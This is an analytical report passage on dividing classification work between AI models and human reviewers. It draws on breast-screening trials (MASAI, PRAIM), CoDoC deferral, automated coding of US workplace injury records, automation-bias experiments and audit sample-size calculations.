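Whether doctors would improve on the "moderate" predictions depends on which mistakes they make. Of the 218 images with that prediction, 100 are referable and 118 are not. The algorithm refers all of them, because Krause and colleagues set it to miss as few cases as possible. Suppose an ophthalmologist catches 75% of the referable cases, as in their test, and clears 90% of the others (a guess). False alarms in this group fall from 118 to about 12, but 25 patients who need a specialist no longer get a referral. If all mistakes count equally, the error rate over all 1,813 images falls from 7.1% to about 2.6%. But if missing a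 referable case is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital would do better to keep the algorithm's referrals.

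## What has routing to people achieved in practice?

The retinopathy study only simulated a division of work. Breast screening programmes have since changed how radiologists' real work is divided. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, where radiologists found 29% more cancers than usual with 44% fewer readings. In the United States, a government agency lets a model classify most of its workplace injury records and leaves the uncertain ones to staff. Both systems route cases by the model's score, not by how often the model gets the predicted class wrong, so they are only indirect evidence for Ji's rule.

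### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and the programme recalls a woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women at four sites in southwest Sweden.

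For a randomly chosen half of the women, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The researchers routed mammograms by score, with one radiologist reading those that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10. They expected about a tenth of mammograms to get each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. For the other half of the women, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

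| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with the software, with a 95% interval from 9% to 51%. The number of false alarms hardly changed.

Routing explains the saved work but probably not the extra cancers found, since removing a second reader can't reveal a cancer. The software also gave the radiologists information. They could see the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after looking at the images unaided. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled 39% of these women. Because the trial introduced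 the routing and this information together, it can't show what either would do alone.

Single reading is less risky if few cancers score below 10. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, the software version that MASAI used put 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in the top band, and a newer version put 93.5% there. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital keeps the same rule.

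The size of the gain is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the software group and 5.1 in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those rates imply that the software group had about 20% more detected cancers among the first 80,000 women and about 60% more among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software. They may be right, but the increase is small enough that it could also be chance.

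Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is an 18% increase, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20%, so the software passed. However, the trial doesn't show that the software reduces interval cancers.

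Those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, so most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light later, or never. Some of the early finds look valuable. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and 23 more cancers still confined to where they started. It will take longer to learn whether finding them early saves lives.

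MASAI took place in one country with low recall rates, using one brand of software and one brand of mammography machine. ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, did not test routing, because software replaced one of the two radiologists for every mammogram. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The review averages the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using the average because the three compared different things. England has started a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), but it has no results yet.

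### Clearing the mammograms that look normal

MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram. A bolder plan lets software clear mammograms that are almost certainly normal. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using old mammograms from German screening sites. In their method, called decision referral, the software labels a mammogram normal if its score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if its score is above an upper one. A radiologist decides the rest.

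The software was less accurate than the average radiologist when it assessed every mammogram alone. On data from two sites not used in its training, it caught 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the other women, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. With decision referral, which left the less clear cases to a radiologist, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.3%, and the software correctly cleared 63% of mammograms without a radiologist. A model that is less accurate than people overall can therefore still improve on their results if it decides only the cases where its score is extreme.

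At these rates, if 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist finds about 5.2 of the cancers and raises 66 false alarms, while decision referral finds 5.4 and raises 57. With another pair of thresholds, decision referral caught 93.3% of cancers but cleared only 91.0% of healthy women. With a third pair, it cleared 95.9% of healthy women but caught 86.8% of cancers, slightly fewer than the radiologist.

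The simulation has two weaknesses. It includes only cancers that the screening programme found, so cancers that both original readers missed can't affect the results for either the radiologists or the software. It also assumes that radiologists accept every confident prediction. Vara, the company that sells the software, paid for the study and employed several of its authors.

A later and much larger observational study, PRAIM, followed radiologists using Vara's software in their daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software, and a woman counted in the software group if at least one of her two readers used it.

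In PRAIM, radiologists read every mammogram, including the more than half that the software tagged as "normal". The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, a warning appeared and the radiologist had to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and changed their minds 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Without the warnings, the other radiologist reading the mammogram might still have spotted some of these cancers, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have gone undetected.

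After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower with the software, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without it. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was smaller, at 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, and recalls were higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

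The groups needed adjusting because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged "normal" with the software and then switched to their old program for the rest. This left the harder cases in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely radiologists were to use the software for each mammogram, given who the readers were and whether it had the "normal" tag. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with the software as without it. Their checks support the method, but PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI, which assigned its groups at random.

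*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports changes in the same direction in Denmark's national programme. With software, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. This comparison wasn't randomised either.

### What people add to the "normal" class

PRAIM also gives an unusually direct measure of what human review adds to one predicted category. In the software group, 154,891 women had mammograms tagged "normal". Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20, or about one in 7,700 of all the women with that tag. They found cancer in one in 64 of the other 105,848 women in the group.

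Radiologists took 39 seconds on average to read a "normal" mammogram. With two readers, that is about 170 hours of reading for each cancer found, along with 94 false alarms. A programme could reasonably decide that those hours would do more good elsewhere.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read. The 56.7% is an estimate for this hypothetical scenario, although people sometimes quote it as a result of the study.

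The scenario may understate the benefit of careful reading. Radiologists in the software group could see the tag, and they read mammograms tagged "normal" faster than other mammograms. In the comparison group, the software would have tagged 107,164 mammograms as "normal", and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or about one in 4,300. The difference between the two groups is borderline statistically significant, and the way radiologists chose their cases may also have contributed to it. Still, it would make sense to measure what radiologists contribute when the tag is hidden before deciding that nobody needs to read the tagged mammograms.

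This applies Ji's rule starting from the most reliable class instead of the least reliable. A manager who knows that "normal" predictions are nearly always right can accept the whole class and send everything else to people. However, the PRAIM categories come from thresholds on a score, so the software's designers could make "normal" more reliable by tagging fewer mammograms as normal. A user of an ordinary black-box classifier can't adjust the classes this way.

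### Learning when to defer

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, also uses only a fixed model's score, but it accounts for how well clinicians do at each score. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) train it on past cases, using the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease, but not the image.

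Suppose the model would call a case with score z healthy. Sending such cases to clinicians catches some patients the model would miss, but adds false alarms. The value of deferring is

λ × P(z | disease) × c(z) − (1 − λ) × P(z | no disease) × f(z),

where c(z) is the share of diseased patients with that score whom clinicians catch, f(z) is the share of healthy patients with that score whom they wrongly flag, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on catching disease. CoDoC defers if the result is positive. Where the model would call the case diseased, the gain is the false alarms that clinicians remove and the loss is the patients they miss.

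For example, suppose 100 past patients had cancer and 10,000 did not. A band of scores just below the model's cut-off contains 10 patients with cancer and 200 without, and clinicians catch 6 of the 10 but wrongly flag 20 of the 200. With λ at 0.5, the value of deferring is 0.5 × 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.029, so CoDoC sends that band to clinicians. The band with the lowest scores contains 2 patients with cancer and 8,000 without, and clinicians catch 1 and wrongly flag 400. Deferring there has a value of 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.015, so CoDoC leaves that band to the model. CoDoC also smooths these calculations across neighbouring scores, which helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases to learn from.

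The next table gives results for 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. "Two readers" includes a third opinion where the programme asked for one.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
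| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Deferring to two readers did slightly better than the existing programme on both measures and needed a third of the readings. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this as 25% fewer false positives, but the percentages in the table work out to a cut of about a fifth.

They also write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than two readers while using 15% of one reader's time. The table doesn't support that. CoDoC with one reader caught 3.2 percentage points fewer cancers than two readers, which is about 13 of the 414 women, and cleared slightly more of the healthy women. A programme might accept missing those cancers to save so much work.

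On one American dataset, CoDoC cleared 90.9% of healthy women, up from 84.5%, and halved the number of readings while catching as many cancers. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the detection rate by three percentage points.

The tuberculosis results are more useful to someone deciding whether to route at all. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial models on chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. For each person, either the model or a radiologist decided whether a laboratory test was needed. CoDoC improved the results of three models, clearing between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four. It didn't improve the results of the two best models.

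To find out why, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate bands of scores for deferral. Even then it barely improved on the two best models, so no rule based on the score alone could have helped much. The radiologists had almost no advantage at any score. An organisation can run the same check on a class list by using the test answers to choose the list. If the best possible list hardly raises accuracy, a list chosen without the test answers won't either.

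All the CoDoC results come from past records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and say it did not take place in working clinics. As with the retinopathy study, nobody knows how well clinicians would read cases if they saw only the ones sent to them.

### Coding workplace injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has routed cases between a model and its staff for more than ten years. Each year it collects about 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries from employers and converts them into standard codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped. The Bureau codes the occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (here, the patient), and sometimes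 a secondary source.

Staff assigned every code until the 2014 survey. Since then, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, a model has assigned a code if its confidence is above a set threshold, and people have assigned the rest. The Bureau routes each code separately, so the model can code a nurse's occupation and leave the event in the same case to a person.

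The bureau started cautiously, and for 2014 the model assigned only 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other kind. By 2016 it assigned 75% of occupation codes, 70% of codes for the nature of the injury and 68% of codes for the part of the body. It assigned a quarter or less of the codes for the event and the source, which were harder. The bureau changed to a neural network for 2018, and for 2019 the model assigned about 85% of all codes across the six tasks, which reduced the review budget to about 15%.

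To compare the model with people, Measure drew 1,000 cases from 2011. Three experts in different regions recoded each case without seeing the original codes, and experts in the national office settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of codes that matched the experts' final answer.

| Code | People | Earlier model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
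| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | – | 85.0% |

The figures for people cover the whole manual process, including checks by state and national reviewers. The neural network beat that process on every task, making 39% fewer errors on average. The task is hard even for the experts. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time when they coded the cases separately.

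Even if the model is better at every task, having people assign some of the codes can raise accuracy, because people can still be better on the cases where the model is unsure. Suppose the network is right on 95% of the 70% of occupation codes it is most confident about. For its overall accuracy to be 78.6%, it must be right on only about 40% of the others. If people are right on 50% of those, giving them the uncertain cases raises overall accuracy to 81.5%, even though people are far less accurate than the model in general.

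The bureau used its 1,000 expert-coded cases to find out where people help. Measure's 2019 presentation, *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, describes the procedure. For each possible threshold, the bureau takes the model's code if the model's confidence is above the threshold and the original human code otherwise, then counts how many codes match the experts' answers. It looks for the threshold that gives the most matches. This method needs the same three facts per case as CoDoC, and it measures the human advantage directly instead of assuming one.

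The same 1,000 cases would be little use for listing error-prone classes. There are more than 800 occupation codes, so the sample has barely one case per code on average. But 1,000 labels can support a single threshold for each task.

The bureau once sent a whole category of cases to people. For the 2020 survey, staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and numerous. This resembles Ji's rule, but the bureau defined the category by words in the report rather than by the model's prediction, and it did not first measure the model's accuracy on those cases. After the bureau added them to the training data, the automated share rose to about 92% for 2021 and 2022.

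It fell again, to 81%, for 2023, when the bureau adopted a new version of its injury codes and could not translate all the old training data cleanly. If a change like this makes the model less confident, a confidence threshold sends more cases to people straight away, whereas a fixed list of classes stays the same. The threshold loses this advantage if the model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident, which is why Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases and checking them continually.

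The bureau's evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial would be. It shows that the model did better than the old manual process on cases from 2011, and that the bureau trusted it with more and more of the work. It doesn't show how the finished statistics compare with what people alone would have produced in the same year.

### Precision by category

An earlier study of injury reports is closer to the class rule because it measured precision separately for each category. In *A combined Fuzzy and Naïve Bayesian strategy* (2011), Marucci-Wellman, Lehto and Corns trained two simple models on 11,000 insurance claims and used them to assign 3,000 others to 18 kinds of event, such as falls.

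The first filter sent a claim to people if the two models disagreed, which happened for 36% of claims. Across the human and computer codes combined, 90% of claims got the right code, and precision was above 0.90 in 11 of the 18 categories. The second filter also sent claims on which the models agreed only weakly, until people had half of all claims. Overall accuracy rose to 95%, and precision was above 0.90 in 17 categories.

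These results probably overstate how well the method works. Expert coders supplied the correct answers for all the claims, so a claim sent to people presumably counts as correct automatically. If so, the computer was right on about 84% of the claims it kept under the first filter. Moving another 14% of claims to people raised overall accuracy by five points, so the computer was wrong on roughly a third of those claims.

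Measure found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' manual process was right 82% of the time on a similar task, with event codes at the same level of detail. At that accuracy, real coders reviewing the extra 14% of claims would have added about 2.5 points instead of five, and possibly less, because claims that are hard for a model to classify may also be hard for people.

Both filters choose individual claims, whatever their category. Ji's rule would instead have sent people every claim the computer had put in the seven categories whose precision was still at or below 0.90 after the first filter. If human codes count as correct, all seven would then have exceeded 0.90 by definition, so precision by category can't show which rule is better. A fair test would give both rules the same number of reviews, use ordinary coders' answers, and count the remaining errors.

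## What can go wrong once people are reviewing?

Once a routing rule is in use, reviewers get a harder mix of cases and know that a model is involved. The least accurate classes can change, and unreviewed predictions no longer get labels.

### How people do on the cases a model finds hard

Volunteers who sort wildlife photographs from the Serengeti correctly judge whether a picture contains an animal about 96% of the time. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that sends people the 1% of pictures the model is least sure about. The model is right on only 58% of those, and subtracting that from the volunteers' overall 96% suggests a human advantage of 38 percentage points.

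The researchers then showed 80 of these doubtful pictures to 198 people recruited online. The recruits, who didn't see the model's answers, were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. If the same rates held for all the doubtful pictures, people would be right on about 60% of them, and their advantage over the model would be two percentage points instead of 38. The recruits probably had less practice than the volunteers, which may explain part of the gap, but many of the pictures were hard for anyone because the animals were distant or camouflaged.

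People can also do well where a model has low confidence. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared human annotators with 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10. For every ten-point drop in a classifier's confidence, its accuracy fell by about ten points and people's by about one. People were less accurate than every classifier overall, but more accurate where the classifiers had low confidence. Accuracy fell for both people and classifiers on pictures that people took longer to label or disagreed about more often. So reviewers can help a lot with pictures that are hard only for a model, but not with those that are also hard for people.

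Other comparisons also find that people and networks make partly different mistakes. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs in 16 classes. It estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's and a network's underlying confidence in each label, compared with about 0.7 between two people's. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) found few significant correlations between people's mistakes and those of three networks, though some of its tests had very few mistakes to compare.

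These studies sort pictures by the model's confidence or correctness, or compare them one by one, so they don't give human accuracy for each predicted class. There is some evidence that it depends on the class. When Steyvers and colleagues combined human and model answers, accounting for which classes each tends to confuse raised accuracy from 92.5% to 92.8% on the least distorted pictures and from 70.7% to 73.8% on the most distorted. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) traced most human errors to classes that differ only in fine detail and classes the annotators didn't know were available. An untrained reviewer may therefore help much more with "couch" predictions than with "shrew" predictions.

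Published figures for human accuracy are a poor substitute for testing one's own reviewers. The annotators in Liu and colleagues' study were right about 82% of the time. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) collected about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures and excluded people who failed attention checks. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, 2021) took one of these judgements at random for each picture and found that 95.4% were right. The 13-point difference between the studies is larger than many of the human advantages over the classifier that a routing plan relies on.

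### Seeing the model's answer

Showing reviewers the model's prediction makes them more likely to agree with it. In the wildlife experiment, seeing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. The loss was bigger because people already tended to answer correctly when the model was right, so fewer of their answers could improve.

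For a class with accuracy θ_k, the average effect of showing the prediction would be

5.1 × θ_k − 8.7 × (1 − θ_k) points,

which is negative whenever θ_k is below about 63%. At 90% accuracy, showing the prediction would add 3.7 points. At the 43% accuracy of "lizard", it would cost 2.8. The exact numbers belong to one yes-or-no task with very difficult pictures, but the direction is awkward for class routing, because the listed classes are the ones where the model's answer is most often wrong.

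A reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake, called correlation neglect, as part of a study of how people combine their own information with an AI's recommendation. Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that a photograph shows a lizard rather than a snake, and a model that is right 70% of the time also answers "lizard". If the two judgements were independent, the reviewer could be 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% sure. If the same blurred outline led both of them to "lizard", the reviewer should still be only about 70% sure.

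Hiding the prediction helps, but it doesn't fully restore people's unaided judgement. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and had them decide whether to treat each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The table covers the decisions for which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong.

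| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

With the prediction hidden, clinicians stopped giving extra unneeded treatments but still missed more of the needed ones. They could see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, so they may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, and every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed. The rise in missed treatments was significant. It was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training might help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

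A hospital that measures h_k with no AI involved could therefore overestimate it. It is safer to test reviewers with the screen and instructions they will have in daily work.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest review of people working with AI, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

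That average is weak evidence about routing, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, as a class list does. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so it is still unclear whether dividing the work in advance helps.

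Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answer with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people who saw its answer 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This favours sending people only the classes where they do better than the AI, but showing them the prediction can still make them less accurate. That happened in the wildlife experiment, even though people were more accurate than the model on the chosen pictures.

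Reviewers can instead answer without seeing the prediction, and a formula then combines the two answers. Kerrigan and colleagues multiply the model's corrected probability for each class by how often people give the reviewer's answer when that class is the true one. Suppose the model gives "lizard" 0.55 and "snake" 0.45, and the reviewer answers "snake". If people say "snake" for 85% of snakes and 10% of lizards, the products are 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 for "snake" and 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 for "lizard". Dividing each by their sum gives "snake" a probability of 87%. If the model had given "lizard" 0.95 and "snake" 0.05, the combined answer would be "lizard", with a probability of 69%.

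On CIFAR-10 pictures, a network alone was wrong 6.1% of the time, a person alone 4.6%, and the two combined 2.9%. Ten labelled cases were enough to fit a useful version of the formula that combines them. But the formula needs trustworthy scores, and it assumes that among cases with the same true class, the person's errors are independent of the model's. Blurred pictures can violate that assumption.

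Reviewers find it hard to weigh their own judgment against the AI's, partly because people judge their own accuracy badly. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated separately how likely the person and the AI were to be right on each case. In an experiment with 293 people, using both estimates led to more appropriate trust in the AI than showing the AI's confidence alone.

### Queues, tired reviewers and changing skill

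A case that waits for review has a cost even if the reviewer gets it right. In the queueing model of Saketos and colleagues, suppose reviewers finish at most one case per period, with probability μ, and each waiting case costs c per period. Clearing a queue of b cases then has an expected waiting cost of

c × b(b + 1) / (2μ).

Review delays grow faster than the number of cases. Suppose a reviewer handles μ cases per hour and each case adds a delay penalty of c for every hour until it is reviewed. If ten cases arrive together, the total penalty is 55c/μ. For twenty it is 210c/μ, nearly four times as much. If the queue is full, the model's answer has to stand. A fixed class list sends the same classes to review however long the queue is, so a burst of "lizard" predictions can crowd out cases where reviewers would improve more on the model's answers. A manager can rank the listed classes in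 advance by how much reviewers improve on the model, and drop the lowest ones on busy days.

Tiredness reduces reviewers' advantage over the classifier. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found that nine of the about 2,500 annotators in Peterson and colleagues' data had accuracy drops of more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Chance probably explains some of the drops, since half a session was only 100 pictures. Professional work may be more tiring than these sessions, which took 15 minutes on average. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing normal mammograms fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning.

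Mou and colleagues trained a router that accounts for how a reviewer's accuracy changes during a session. In simulations based on one of the annotators who tired, the final answers were 93.7% accurate with this router and 90.4% accurate with one that ignored time. Without feedback on whether the annotator's latest answers were right, the router still reached 93.3%. So when tiredness follows a regular pattern, a simple timetable that sends people fewer cases late in a shift may capture most of the benefit.

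Reviewers also join, leave and improve with practice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for routing cases when the available experts and their accuracy change. Under certain assumptions, the method's total loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3). With eight times as many cases, the bound on this excess is four times as high, so the bound on the average excess per case halves.

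To keep learning, the method sometimes picks an available option at random instead of the one that looks best. This matters for people as well as models because, as Mou and colleagues point out, a system that rarely sends cases to an expert can't detect when that expert recovers. The method also needs data on whether each chosen answer was right, including the automated ones. Few organisations have this data unless they collect it deliberately.

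### When the list goes out of date

As in Altman and Bland's liver-scan example, a predicted class becomes less accurate when the true class becomes rarer, even if the model stays the same. Let s be the model's sensitivity for the class, f the share of other cases that it wrongly puts in the class, and π the share of all cases that truly belong there. Bayes' rule gives

θ_k = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

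The table uses s = 90% and f = 5%.

| True share of cases (π) | Share of predictions | Predicted-class accuracy (θ_k) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 3% | 7.6% | 36% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |

When the class makes up 10% of cases, two in three predictions of it are right. When it makes up 1%, fewer than one in six are, because false alarms from the other 99% of cases outnumber the correct predictions. A disease that fades after winter could drop from the middle of the ranking to the bottom within weeks, and move back up the next year.

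The middle column gives a warning that needs no labels, since anyone can count predictions. If q is the share of predictions that fall in the class, then

π = (q − f) / (s − f),

so a fall in q from 13.5% to 5.85% implies that π has fallen from 10% to 1%. The organisation can then recalculate θ_k as sπ/q. This only works if s and f have stayed the same, and it is fragile for rare classes. If f were really 5.5% instead of 5%, the same count would imply an accuracy of about 6%, not 15%. A change in q is therefore a good reason to label more predictions of that class, but not a replacement for labelling them.

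Suppliers also update their models, sometimes without telling customers. An update can improve overall accuracy and still make predictions of some classes less accurate. A customer can detect updates by sending the same few hundred inputs every week and comparing the answers. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same input, any difference means something has changed.

Old labels remain useful after a model update because they describe the cases. The customer can run the new model on every labelled case and calculate the new accuracies without buying more labels. However, if the labels came from an active search, they over-represent the classes that the old model did badly on. Suppose an expert had labelled 100 of 1,000 "lizard" predictions and 10 of 1,000 "keyboard" predictions. Each labelled "lizard" case should count as 10 cases and each "keyboard" case as 100. Weights this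 uneven may make the new estimates very uncertain, so a modest random test set kept for updates is easier to use.

### When the labels are wrong

A class can also seem error-prone because its reference labels are wrong. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that nearly 6% of the labels were wrong in each of the CIFAR-100 test set and the ImageNet validation set, two of the datasets that Ji and colleagues used.

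If a share e of the labels in a class is wrong, and wrong labels rarely match the model's wrong predictions, the measured accuracy is about

θ_k × (1 − e).

If 6% of the labels are wrong in every class, a class with 96% true accuracy has a measured accuracy of 90%, and one with 50% has a measured accuracy of 47%, so their order stays the same. Label errors can change the ranking when they are concentrated in a few classes. If the model is right 72% of the time in a class where a quarter of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy there is 54%, low enough to put the class among the ten least accurate on CIFAR-100. If that class is sent to reviewers in place of one whose true accuracy is 54%, and reviewers are equally accurate on both, the mistake adds 18 errors per 10,000 cases.

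Cheap labels can make many classes at once look less accurate than they are. If single annotators like those in Liu and colleagues' study supplied the labels, even a perfect classifier would appear to be right only about 82% of the time. Wrong labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because a model that learned from mislabelled pictures can repeat the mistake and be marked correct if the test labels contain the same one.

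Rechecking the labels of the listed classes is practical because there are only a few such classes. A second expert should recheck the predictions that the first expert marked as wrong, along with a random sample of those marked as right. Rechecking just the ones marked as wrong can only raise the measured accuracy, because it never finds a wrong label that happens to match a wrong prediction.

### Classes that nobody checks

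Reviewers check only predictions in the listed classes, so their answers can justify removing a class such as "lizard" from the list, but not adding an unreviewed class such as "keyboard". If the classifier gets worse at an unreviewed class, the errors can therefore continue for years.

The remedy is an audit, in which experts label a small random sample of the automated predictions. Suppose a class has had an accuracy of p₀, and the organisation wants to notice a fall to p₁. It raises an alarm when the audit finds more errors than chance would easily produce. The number of labels needed is roughly

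n = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²,

where a = 2.33 keeps false alarms to about 1% and b = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall.

For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is about 110. The organisation would expect 11 errors in 110 labels if nothing had changed, and would raise the alarm at 19. A ten-point fall takes about 65 labels to notice if the class starts at 95% and about 200 if it starts at 75%. These numbers assume that p₀ is well known. If it is estimated from about 200 earlier labels, noticing the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 audit labels, and if it is estimated from only 100, it takes roughly 1,000. A stricter limit on false alarms is hard to avoid when there are many classes, because at 5% per class, 90 classes that had not got worse would set off four or five false alarms in every round.

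A much larger fall in accuracy takes far fewer labels to detect. If accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, ten labels are enough, with an alarm that goes off at four errors.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a week, split evenly among 100 predicted classes, and people review ten of those classes. The other 90 classes contain 9,000 automated predictions a week. The table shows how long an audit takes to collect enough labels for one class.

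| Share of automated predictions audited | Labels per week | Fall from 90% to 80% | Fall from 90% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 110 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 450 | 22 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 900 | 11 weeks | 1 week |

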